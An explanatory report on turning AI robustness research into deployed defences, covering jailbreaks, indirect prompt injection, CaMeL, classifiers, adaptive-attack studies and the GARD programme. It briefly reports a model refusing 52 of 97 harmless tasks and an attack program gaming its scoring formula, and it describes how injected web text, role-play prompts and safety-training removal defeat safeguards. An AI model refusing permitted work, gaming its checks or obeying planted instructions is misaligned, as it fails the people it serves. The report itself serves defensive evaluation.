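# Moving AI Robustness and Jailbreak-Defence Research into Deployed Systems

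## What moves from research into products

Research on AI robustness studies how AI systems behave when people try to make them misbehave, and how developers can prevent it. A method from that research protects people only once someone builds it into a system in use and keeps it working there. This process is called transition. *Crossing the “Valley of Death”* (Maughan, Balenson and colleagues, 2013), written at the US Department of Homeland Security and the research institute SRI International, describes transition in cybersecurity. The "valley of death" is the gap between a finished research project and a working product. According to *Transition to Practice*, an archived web page of the same department, only a small fraction of the research in federal laboratories reaches the market.

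### How people mislead models

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the model misclassifies it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. The network labels the original "panda" but gives the altered copy a different label, though the two look identical to a human.

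Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple arithmetic. Much of what a classifier does amounts to multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. One pixel that changes by an invisible amount hardly moves the sum. But if every pixel changes by at most ε, each in the direction that its weight favours, then over n pixels with an average weight of size m the sum can move by as much as ε × m × n, and n is very large for a photograph. In their demonstration the change per pixel was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. (Researchers still argue over whether this is the whole explanation.)

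Developers usually train a language model to decline some requests. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose a school's tutoring chatbot may give hints but not finished answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the solution aloud, and the chatbot writes the play with the solution included. Developers care much more about jailbreaks when the withheld answer concerns weapons. They worry most about a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the model to answer most of the harmful requests in a domain.

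In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read. Suppose the owner of a recipe page adds a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells AI readers to praise a certain saucepan. An assistant asked to summarise the page then praises the saucepan in its summary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that this works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading matter through the same channel. A company can ban an account that keeps trying jailbreaks, but banning the user does not help against indirect prompt injection, because the user is usually the victim rather than the attacker.

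Researchers had fooled spam filters by 2004, but the field took off in 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to fool neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues, one of the two groups, coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For about a decade, the standard test was a narrow one of whether changing each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount would change an image's label. After ChatGPT brought language models to a mass public in 2022, much of the field turned to them, and the problem became harder even to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that researchers have no agreed limit on what an attacker may type and no formal definition of a harmful answer, while even the older pixel problem remains largely unsolved. Vassilev and colleagues count three families of image defence that have withstood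 strong attacks, though each reduces accuracy or requires more computation. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author of *Position*, was therefore a little too harsh when he said that the field wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and "got nowhere", as quoted by the policy group ARI in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*.

### What a paper supplies and what a product needs

Some research outputs are defences. A training method changes the model. Adversarial training, for example, adds altered inputs, paired with their correct labels, to the training data. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A system design limits the damage when the model is tricked, for example by denying a model that reads web pages permission to send email.

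Research outputs made for testing can also move into use. Vassilev and colleagues list open-source attack tools (Garak, PyRIT) that help developers find weaknesses in their own models. They also list benchmarks (HarmBench for jailbreaks, AgentDojo for prompt injection), which are fixed sets of tests that make results comparable. DARPA's *GARD*, a US defence research programme, released a testbed, a toolbox and a dataset for testing.

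Sometimes only a finding moves from research into products. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without the mathematical optimisation common in the academic literature. A company that learns this can deal with these simple methods first. The 100 examples may not be the total, though, because any page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain.

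A deployed defence needs several things that a paper rarely provides. One is a team responsible for fixing it when it fails. Maughan and colleagues describe technologies that go unused because the funding stopped and the researchers moved on. Another is an acceptable cost and delay. SmoothLLM, a published defence, runs the model on several randomly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, so a service using ten copies pays for ten answers to deliver one.

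A defence also has to let ordinary users' legitimate requests through. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a chatbot that should discuss mustard but refuse to discuss mustard gas, and warns that a clumsy filter may block students of nuclear physics. Rando and colleagues note that a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. The defence also needs monitoring and updates, because new attacks keep appearing after it has been tested.

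### Counting a safeguard's errors

Disputes about whether a safeguard is good enough usually concern four counts. In this hypothetical example, a safety classifier screens 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful.

| | Classifier flags | Classifier lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
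| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Even at these rates, more than half of the flagged requests (99 of 189) were harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common. If only 10 requests in 10,000 were harmful and both rates stayed the same, the classifier would catch 9 of them and flag about 100 harmless ones.

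A system's owner can nearly always catch more attacks by flagging more requests, but this also produces more false positives. A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for many products. By comparison, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a safeguard from the AI company Anthropic refused 0.05% of live traffic, or 5 requests in 10,000.

Attack success rate is the share of all attempts that get the attacker what they wanted. If the 100 harmful requests in the table are all jailbreak attempts, and the model answers each of the 10 that the classifier misses, the rate is 10%. If the model declines 4 of those 10, the rate falls to 6%.

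Robustness is easy to measure for an image classifier because each label is either right or wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network that reads handwritten digits, and it misread 89.4% of their adversarial examples. After adversarial training, a network of the same kind misread 17.9%. They measured this improvement against only one attack, the same one they had used to generate the training examples. When the adversarially trained network misread an example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

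Researchers often use another language model to judge whether a text answer was harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that many such judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, even when the answer is harmless, which inflates the attack success rate. The rate also applies to a single attempt, whereas attackers can try again. At 10% per attempt, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and an attacker who learns from each failure will probably do better.

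### The steps and who takes them

Maughan and colleagues set out a sequence of steps for cybersecurity research that also applies to AI with small changes. The sixth step below comes from ARI's account of the layers around Anthropic's models.

1. The organisation that will use the product, such as a bank with a customer chatbot, tells researchers and funders what goes wrong and what it can tolerate.
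2. A funder turns those needs into a research agenda and a call for proposals. Applicants have to state how mature their idea is and by what route it could come into use.
3. An academic group or a company laboratory develops the method and tests it on realistic data from the start.
4. People who did not build the method try to break it. They may be a hired red team or a government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute.
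5. The AI company fits the method to its product and tries it on real traffic, perhaps first as a shadow deployment, in which the safeguard's decisions go on record and have no effect.
6. The company switches the safeguard on and looks after it. It reviews conversations after the fact, pays outsiders who report jailbreaks, and repairs what they find.
7. Other organisations take the method up, through a licence, the purchase of a start-up or an open-source release.

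The steps are less orderly in practice. Maughan and colleagues draw them as a circle because a pilot often changes what users ask for. A large AI company may also carry out most of the steps itself, which is quick but leaves academic groups with no obvious way to take part. As evidence that the sequence works, Maughan and colleagues offer three successes from the department's own programme: a secure USB device, a botnet detector and an open-source intrusion detection system. These show that a project can move from research into a product, but the paper gives no success rate, and none of the three had to protect an AI model.

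### Where transitions stall

Weak evaluation causes problems early, at the research stage. Vassilev and colleagues document a history of researchers publishing defences that they had tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke. The same problem appears in newer areas. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that search the web over many rounds and write up the results, covers 14 works that evaluate defences. Almost none tried an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

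Unrealistic tests are another problem, because a strong attack in an artificial setting is weak evidence of how a product would fare. In the same survey, 55.9% of the works tested on simulated or offline material and 32.4% on the live web. Researchers also tend to study a model on its own, whereas companies run it inside a larger system. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, while practitioners worry more about tampering with training data and model theft.

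Cost can be an obstacle both before and after deployment. Turning a prototype into dependable software takes money that a research grant may not cover, and the deployed defence then adds to the cost of every request. Outside researchers also face legal risk. Attacking a live service without permission may breach its terms of use or a computer-crime law, so they may reasonably decide to study something else.

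Incentives also affect what moves from research into products. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences the ratio was 2.1 to 1. Zhang argues that this is because an attack paper has to break one system once, whereas reviewers expect a defence to hold across many models and attackers. In *Foundational Cybersecurity Research* (2017), the National Academies also say that rewards for frequent publication compete with the slower work of validating results and moving them into practice.

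Zhang's overall ratio is fairly weak evidence for such a broad complaint. It counts papers that reviewers chose to cite, and the most lopsided reviews were about a particular kind of attack. At several leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS and ICML, defence papers were in the majority. Zhang also concedes that companies have little reason to publish the defences they run, so the public record may understate the defences they use.

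## Choosing a defence that holds up against an attacker who adapts

### Who attacks, and what would stop them

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot that can issue refunds. A customer may try to talk it into a refund he isn't owed. A stranger may plant instructions in a product review telling the chatbot to send him customers' addresses. The shop can guard against both without making the model harder to fool. It can cap automatic refunds at £20, which leaves the customer little to gain, and it can keep addresses away from any model that reads reviews.

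Security engineers use a threat model to set out who might attack, with what access, and for what gain. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and knows its defences. One with black-box access can only send inputs and read the answers, like any user of an online service, and grey-box access is anything in between. A developer who releases a model for download gives everyone white-box access. Classifiers around the model then give no protection, because whoever downloads it can leave them out, and its safety training is easy to undo. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that researchers spent $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 while preserving its abilities.

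A robust model can also cost more than the attacks it prevents. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that this is the position of most companies. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on honest inputs. They work out when the exchange is worth making. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. The ordinary model gets a share 1 − A of honest inputs wrong and (they assume the worst) every attack. The robust model gets 1 − A + z of everything wrong. If all mistakes cost the same, the two models break even when

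z = A × p.

For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks in 1% of its inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust version must be at least 94.05% accurate. The cost of the extra training would raise that minimum.

The result depends heavily on assuming that all mistakes cost the same. Raff and colleagues concede that a fraudster who obtains a loan may move the money out of reach, whereas an honest customer who receives one by mistake may return it. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, then by the same equation the robust model is worthwhile as long as its accuracy stays above about 86.3%.

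Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper ways to make attacks rarer. A company can require a credit card at sign-up, add hand-written rules, and retrain every quarter so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate how many are attacks. In one of their cases, a Chinese government tax office used face recognition to validate invoices, and criminals animated stolen photographs to pass the check and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues suggest that registering people in person and issuing them cryptographic keys would have helped far more than a better face model.

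They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products, because these face attackers with the money or the motive to persist. A company that ships its model to customers' own computers is also exposed, because an attacker can take the program apart at leisure. They call robust machine learning one of the only viable remedies for the anti-virus product Cylance.

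The argument is convincing for an ordinary company with an ordinary classifier, though the probabilities behind it are the authors' own judgements. It is weaker for language models. Raff and colleagues rate most kinds of attack as unrealistic, impractical or solvable by other means. The kind they call realistic is an outsider using normal access to trick a finished model, which describes jailbreaks and prompt injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found injected instructions on public web pages, so p is above zero for any assistant that browses. The break-even sum also includes only the company's own losses, but a weapons recipe would mostly harm other people. The advice to look for solutions outside the model first still applies, and some of the most promising defences against prompt injection follow it.

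### How the defences work and where they are in use

Safety training changes the model itself. Developers train it to decline harmful requests, including known jailbreaks. To defend against prompt injection, they can also teach it an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything in a web page or an email. A model that has learned this ranking should treat a hidden line praising a saucepan as part of the page and carry on with the summary its user asked for.

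Rewriting the model's prompt is a related defence that takes less compute than this training and leaves the model unchanged. Spotlighting marks or encodes the untrusted text so the model can tell where it came from. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Google uses both training and spotlighting in Chrome's browsing agent, a version of its Gemini model that can click and type on websites. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, reports that the training used known attacks and that spotlighting is meant to steer the model towards the user's instructions. He also says that a model exposed to web content remains inherently vulnerable, which is why Chrome has further layers of defence.

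Circuit breakers act on the model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Researchers identify the patterns that accompany harmful output, then train the model so that its answer breaks down when those patterns arise. The technique is appealing because harmful answers have more in common than the endless ways of requesting them. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used it in its Cygnet models. In a late 2024 contest, participants attacked 25 models without knowing which was which. According to an AI Frontiers article, two Cygnet prototypes were the only models to show significant resistance. This is encouraging, but Gray Swan ran the contest, one of its co-founders co-wrote the article, and circuit breakers were only part of the prototypes' defences.

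Safety classifiers are popular because a company can update them without retraining the main model. AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. Google offers a detector called Model Armor, and Chrome runs a prompt-injection classifier on every page its agent reads.

All these methods depend on a model recognising an attack. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, instead limits what an attack can do once untrusted text has misled a model. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's pattern of using two language models in separate roles. Suppose a user asks an agent (a model that can operate tools such as email) to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the procedure as follows.

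1. The privileged model receives the user's request but never the notes. It writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to the colleague.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which writes the summary and has no access to any tool.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before every tool call it applies a security policy, which may forbid, for example, emailing private data to someone with no right to read it.

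An instruction hidden in the notes can still spoil the summary, but it can't add a second email to the program, because the privileged model finished writing the program before the notes were opened. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, with comparable task performance.

Planning in advance makes an agent less flexible, though. If the notes turn out to refer to another file for the decisions, an ordinary agent opens that file, while a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL agents completed substantially fewer tasks, though the loss was smaller for the strongest models. The loss is much worse for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planner has to prepare for every pop-up and failed click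 without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues built such a system in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, and it retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

The guarantee also covers only which actions the agent can take, not which of the planned branches it follows. Foerster and colleagues showed that a fake cookie notice could lead their agent to click on an advertisement, because dismissing cookie notices was already in the plan. Policies can catch some misuse of data, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies because each one inspects only a single tool call. The guarantee also doesn't carry over when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave every agent in a team its own CaMeL protection, and an attack still succeeded because one agent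 passed untrusted text to the next as part of an instruction. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection and 0.2% with individual protection. Sending data between agents through a separate channel reduced the rate to zero.

Parker states that Chrome's User Alignment Critic is "inspired partially" by CaMeL and by the two-model pattern, and Berschadski (2026) repeats this in *Future Mode Part 2* for Chrome's auto browse feature. The critic is a separate model that approves or vetoes each action the agent proposes. It receives a description of the action but none of the page's unfiltered content, so a malicious page cannot give it instructions directly.

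In CaMeL the model that plans never reads untrusted text, whereas Chrome's planner reads web pages and Google has instead isolated the critic that checks its actions. This lets the agent react to what it finds, as a browsing agent almost has to, but it gives up the guarantee that a page cannot alter the plan. An injected action goes ahead if the critic approves it and no other defence blocks it.

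Other parts of Chrome's design are closer to conventional security. The browser limits the agent to websites relevant to its task, although the first release used a simpler version that did not yet separate sites the agent may only read from sites it may act on. The browser also checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. The agent is also meant to pause before making a purchase or sending a message, but there a model helps decide what counts as sensitive. Google explains the reasons for this design in its two accounts but gives no attack success rate in either.

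### Why published defences fail later tests

A robustness test looks for the worst case, and a weak search can easily miss it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the quantity of interest as

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x).

Here x is an input, f(x) is the model's output, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures how far the output moves. In practice, a researcher can try only some members of C(x) and reports the largest change found. The true worst case is at least that large and may be much larger. A weak attack therefore makes a defence look more robust than it is, even when the researcher is honest.

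For years, researchers improvised defences for image classifiers. Schwinn and colleagues say that later evaluations showed most of these defences were flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. Many relied on obscurity, making it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses without removing the weaknesses themselves.

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini describes a defence, published at a leading security conference, that had 92% accuracy on ordinary images. When he ran the authors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. He changed one character in the code so that the attack searched in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. The authors gave an explanation for the odd result in their paper, but they would have done better to treat it as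 evidence that their attack was broken.

Researchers can test image defences reliably because the calculation that trains a classifier can also search for inputs that fool it. Carlini says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, but he doesn't think anyone can do this for language models. Text is made of separate words, which an attacker cannot change by tiny amounts, and automated attacks on language models often fail even when there is no defence. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, and people working by trial and error still find jailbreaks that automated attacks miss.

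In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested how much this had distorted published results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences, choosing and tuning the methods for each one. They followed the original papers' test procedures where they could, assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and checked by hand that the successes were real. Most of the attacks were programs that proposed an input, scored the result and tried again. The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

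The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. On AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%, and MetaSecAlign, a training method, let through 2%. Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether a text disrupts a secret test task, missed almost no attacks in its original evaluation. The table shows the results of the strongest automated attacks in the study.

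| Kind of defence | Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| Prompt wording | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| Prompt wording | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | all cases tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | over 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
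| Secret check | Data Sentinel | all cases tested |
| Secret check | MELON | 95% |

The human participants beat every challenge in the contest. Nasr and colleagues also compared them with automated search on a selected subset of scenarios. Automated search succeeded in 69% of these, and the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

These numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests differed. They also describe what a determined attacker eventually achieves, and most individual attempts failed. In one contest scenario, 11.1% of submissions beat an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro running in its reasoning mode, and 0.4% beat the same model with MELON. In another scenario, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard added. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the rise is probably noise from a single scenario with self-selected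 participants. MELON's apparent benefit also comes from a single scenario, so it may be noise too.

The automated attackers also had advantages that a real attacker may lack. For example, when attacking detectors, they received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. But an attacker without scores can still learn from whether an attempt worked, and the contest participants did well without knowing that a defence might be present.

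Every defence in the table depends on a model's learned behaviour. None isolates the planner as CaMeL does, so the study doesn't show that such designs fail. Five of its authors had also helped write the CaMeL paper, which is a reason to want people with no connection to CaMeL to attack it just as hard. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that an outside group, Garby and colleagues, found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter loses track of untrusted data's influence on a value.

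### Judging a paper's claim

Someone deciding whether their company should build on a published defence can't repeat the study by Nasr and colleagues for every candidate, but they can spot most weak claims by using the paper and its code to answer a few questions.

1. Did the testers design an attack for this defence? A fixed list of old jailbreaks shows only that the defence stops old jailbreaks. The attackers should know how the defence works, and some of them should be people. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to find its weaknesses.

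2. How large was the attack budget? The paper should state how many attempts the attackers made and how much computation they used, and preferably show how success grows with both. One standard automated attack uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short string. A hosted service could notice an account that sends so many, whereas someone with a downloaded copy can run them unobserved. Success after 10, 1,000 and 100,000 attempts is therefore more useful to a company than a single rate.

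3. Do the results make sense? A bigger budget should help the attacker. For image classifiers there is another check, which is that an attacker free to change the image without limit should always win, if only by swapping in a different picture. Schwinn and colleagues warn that this check doesn't transfer easily to language models, because current automated attacks can fail even without limits.

4. How many trials lie behind a zero? Peters-Gill and colleagues recorded no successes in 949 attempts per model with their multi-agent design, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%. In a smaller check of ordinary CaMeL they recorded none in 5. A defence that fails 45% of the time would still get through five trials unbeaten about once in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

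5. Who decided what counted as success? Schwinn and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as judges are often only slightly better than guessing. Nasr and colleagues found that their own attack program sometimes learned to please the scoring formula without achieving anything, so somebody should read a sample of the transcripts.

6. What happened to ordinary tasks? The paper should report the same harmless tasks with and without the defence, on the model that the company means to use. Even this can mislead. In the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks although they contained no injected instructions, possibly because it associated the benchmark's setting with attacks.

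7. Has anyone else tried to break it? Independent testers need the code, and ideally a simple page where they can type inputs. They also need models that stay the same, since a company may alter a hosted model between the original test and the repeat. A defence that nobody outside has attacked may be good, but its published number should carry little weight.

The fourth and sixth questions matter more as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured no successful attacks on GPT-5.5 in their benchmark, even without added protection. They caution against calling the model immune, because large-scale adaptive tests have beaten every frontier model they covered. A benchmark can't measure whether a new defence reduces successful attacks if the undefended model already scores zero.

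### What layers add

Companies deploy defences that they know to be imperfect, and they usually justify this by combining several. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three layers of defence each miss 1 attack in 10, and their misses are independent, 1 attack in 1,000 gets through all three. But if the same attacks beat every layer, the second and third add nothing, and 100 in 1,000 get through. Real systems lie somewhere between the two, and a small overlap in what the layers miss is enough to account for most of the attacks that get through.

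| How the failures overlap | Attacks that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
| 1% of attacks beat all three layers, and the rest meet independent failures | about 11 |
| The second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them | 25 |
| The same attacks beat all three | 100 |

In every row, each layer can miss 10% of attacks when tested alone, so testing the layers separately cannot show which row applies. To find out, a company has to take the attacks that beat the first layer and run them against the second. It also has to count the harmless requests that the layers block. If each of the three layers independently blocks 1% of harmless requests, together they block nearly 3% (1 − 0.99³).

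An adaptive attacker pushes a system towards the bottom of the table by adjusting one input until it gets past every layer at once. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept succeeding when they combined several guardrails, but they don't give a figure for the combinations, so we don't know how much the guardrails' failures overlap. Some overlap is to be expected because the three detectors in the study whose workings are public are all small language models trained on similar mixtures of harmless text and known attacks, so an input that one misses will often get past another.

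Layers that fail for different reasons should do better. A cleverly worded web page may fool both Chrome's planner and its injection classifier, but the wording has no effect on a fixed list of banking sites. Chrome's critic is an intermediate case. Google built both the critic and the planner with Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses, but the page's author can influence the critic only through the action the planner proposes.

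Whether an imperfect defence is worth having depends on which attacks do the harm. Suppose a filter faces 990 casual attacks and 10 skilled ones, and stops 90% of the casual attacks but none of the skilled ones. It lets through 109 of the 1,000 attacks, 99 casual and 10 skilled. If every successful attack does equal harm, as with spam, the filter removes 89% of the damage and is clearly worth having. If a skilled success does 1,000 times as much harm as a casual one, total harm falls only from 10,990 units to 10,099, or about 8%. Nasr and colleagues accept a modest case for detectors, which is that they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers.

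Even an 8% reduction may be worth a small fee, if the company doesn't relax its other precautions because of it. With the chatbot's refunds capped at £20, 1,000 fraudulent requests would cost the shop at most £20,000. Suppose the shop installs a filter that stops 90% of them and, feeling safer, raises the cap to £2,000. The 100 requests that still succeed could then cost it £200,000.

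## Paying for the work between a paper and a product

Suppose a university group invents a detector for prompt injection, and the shop with the refund chatbot wants to use it. A research grant of £400,000 paid for the invention and ended when the group published. The shop has a budget for installing products that already work. Neither budget covers rewriting the researchers' code so that it runs reliably, testing it on customers' real messages, or fixing it when it breaks. If the rewriting and testing cost £600,000 and upkeep then costs £250,000 a year, the total cost of inventing the detector and using it for five years is £2.25 million, of which the grant covered 18%.

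These figures are invented, but the funding gap has ordinary causes. Grant committees look for new results, and adapting last year's detector to this year's model doesn't count as one. The shop's managers can't easily justify spending £600,000 on a method that may fail against the first attacker who studies it. It is even harder to find someone to take on the upkeep, because the researchers have started another project and the shop can't retrain a detector it didn't build.

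### How long research software lasts

Open-source tools for testing and strengthening models provide some evidence on upkeep. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 of these tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a tool as active if someone had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and one had been archived by its owner, which makes the code read-only.

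The median tool became inactive about 3.4 years after its first change. A tool counts as inactive once it has gone 180 days without a change, so work on the median tool stopped after about 2.9 years, roughly the length of a research grant. An estimated 30% of tools are still active after five years.

DEEPSEC, an academic tool with 16 attacks and 13 defences, is an extreme case. One contributor made five changes to it in 2019 and none since. CleverHans had over 6,400 GitHub stars (users' public bookmarks), more than any other tool in the study, but its last change was in 2023. Someone choosing a tool by its popularity could easily pick one that nobody maintains.

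Owotogbe and colleagues point out that an inactive tool may still work, and a finished program may need few changes. But robustness tools age faster than most software. They depend on machine-learning frameworks that keep changing, and a tool without the latest attacks can make a weak model look safe. The researchers didn't ask maintainers why they stopped, so the study can't show that money was the reason, though they cite earlier research that links such declines in activity to the end of a publication or funding cycle.

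### What GARD set out to do

The US defence research agency DARPA has funded one of the larger attempts to put robustness research into use, a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which it announced in 2019. Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) quotes the agency's description of the field as "increasingly pessimistic", because defences were proving harder to design than attacks. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software read as a 45 mph speed limit, and criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks chosen in advance.

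GARD's three aims were to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, build defences that work against broad categories of attack, and create a testbed for evaluating those defences in realistic scenarios.

Intel led one of several teams in the programme with the Georgia Institute of Technology, and described its share as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. IBM, Google Research, the University of Chicago, the non-profit MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies built the shared tools. The Pentagon requested $10 million for fiscal 2024, the programme's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. It requested nothing for 2025 because the work was ending.

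The tools came out in December 2021, and DARPA (2021) describes four of them.

1. Armory is the testbed. A researcher supplies a model and its defence, and Armory runs known attacks against them in a chosen scenario. Other researchers can repeat the test exactly or change the scenario to see whether the result holds.
2. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is a library of attacks and defences written in the programming language Python. Armory takes most of its attacks from ART.
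3. APRICOT is a dataset for testing object detectors against adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that an attacker places in a scene to make the software misread it.
4. The Self-Study repository, from Google Research, contains defences that are known to be broken. Researchers practise on them, learning to find the faults before they evaluate their own work.

The fourth was a sensible response to weak testing, a flaw later exposed in many published defences. Armory runs only known attacks, but people can learn to design new ones with the practice defences.

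IBM started ART in 2018, according to VentureBeat, and moved it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in 2020. DARPA then paid for improvements through GARD. Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme had taken IBM's existing library and "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*).

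### What the Pentagon took over

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, announced that the agency had passed some of GARD's tools and capabilities to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). He said that DARPA works early in the research pipeline, whereas CDAO can spread a technology across the whole department. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon formed CDAO only in 2022. GARD had been running for about three years by then, so its eventual customer can't have helped to set the programme's requirements.

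CDAO used GARD's work in its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which was meant to close the kind of gap that the shop faces. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), a set of slides, shows researchers on one side and military programmes on the other, with great demand for AI but little expertise or central investment. JATIC was to bring existing test research to the programmes by making it more mature and easier to use. The office had surveyed military programmes and found that they were paying for their own test resources but consistently wanted shared ones.

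JATIC dealt entirely with testing models, and at first only with models that classify images or detect objects in them. CDAO's reasons are that such tools suit many missions and that the later stages of testing require knowledge of the particular mission. Both reasons favour a test library over a defence. The same set of attacks can test a drone's camera software and a satellite's, but each would need its own adversarial training, and the people responsible for each would have to accept any loss of accuracy.

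IBM then worked with JATIC to build a version of ART for military testers, called the Hardened Extension of ART, or HEART. IBM's *Introduction to HEART* describes it as a curated subset of ART with guides, quality checks and a simple interface for people who write little code. HEART follows JATIC's common protocols, so testers can use it with the other tools without writing custom code to connect them. *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, the page for a conference talk, mentions drones and surveillance as intended uses.

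HEART is the clearest example of attack and testing tools moving into use without defences. Owotogbe and colleagues count 74 attacks and 37 defences in ART. IBM's *Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART)* lists three main modules, which generate attacks, connect them to the model under test, and measure the results. None of them provides defences. A military tester can use HEART to discover that a model misidentifies a tank, but will have to look elsewhere for a way to fix it.

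Armory also got funding from a second customer. GARD's version was due to be archived in 2024. Two Six Technologies turned it into a library that anyone can install, and credits both the DARPA contract and a US Army contract for JATIC. When things go well, a new customer takes over the cost of this work as the old one leaves. But the Army contract will end too, and Armory will then need a third source of money.

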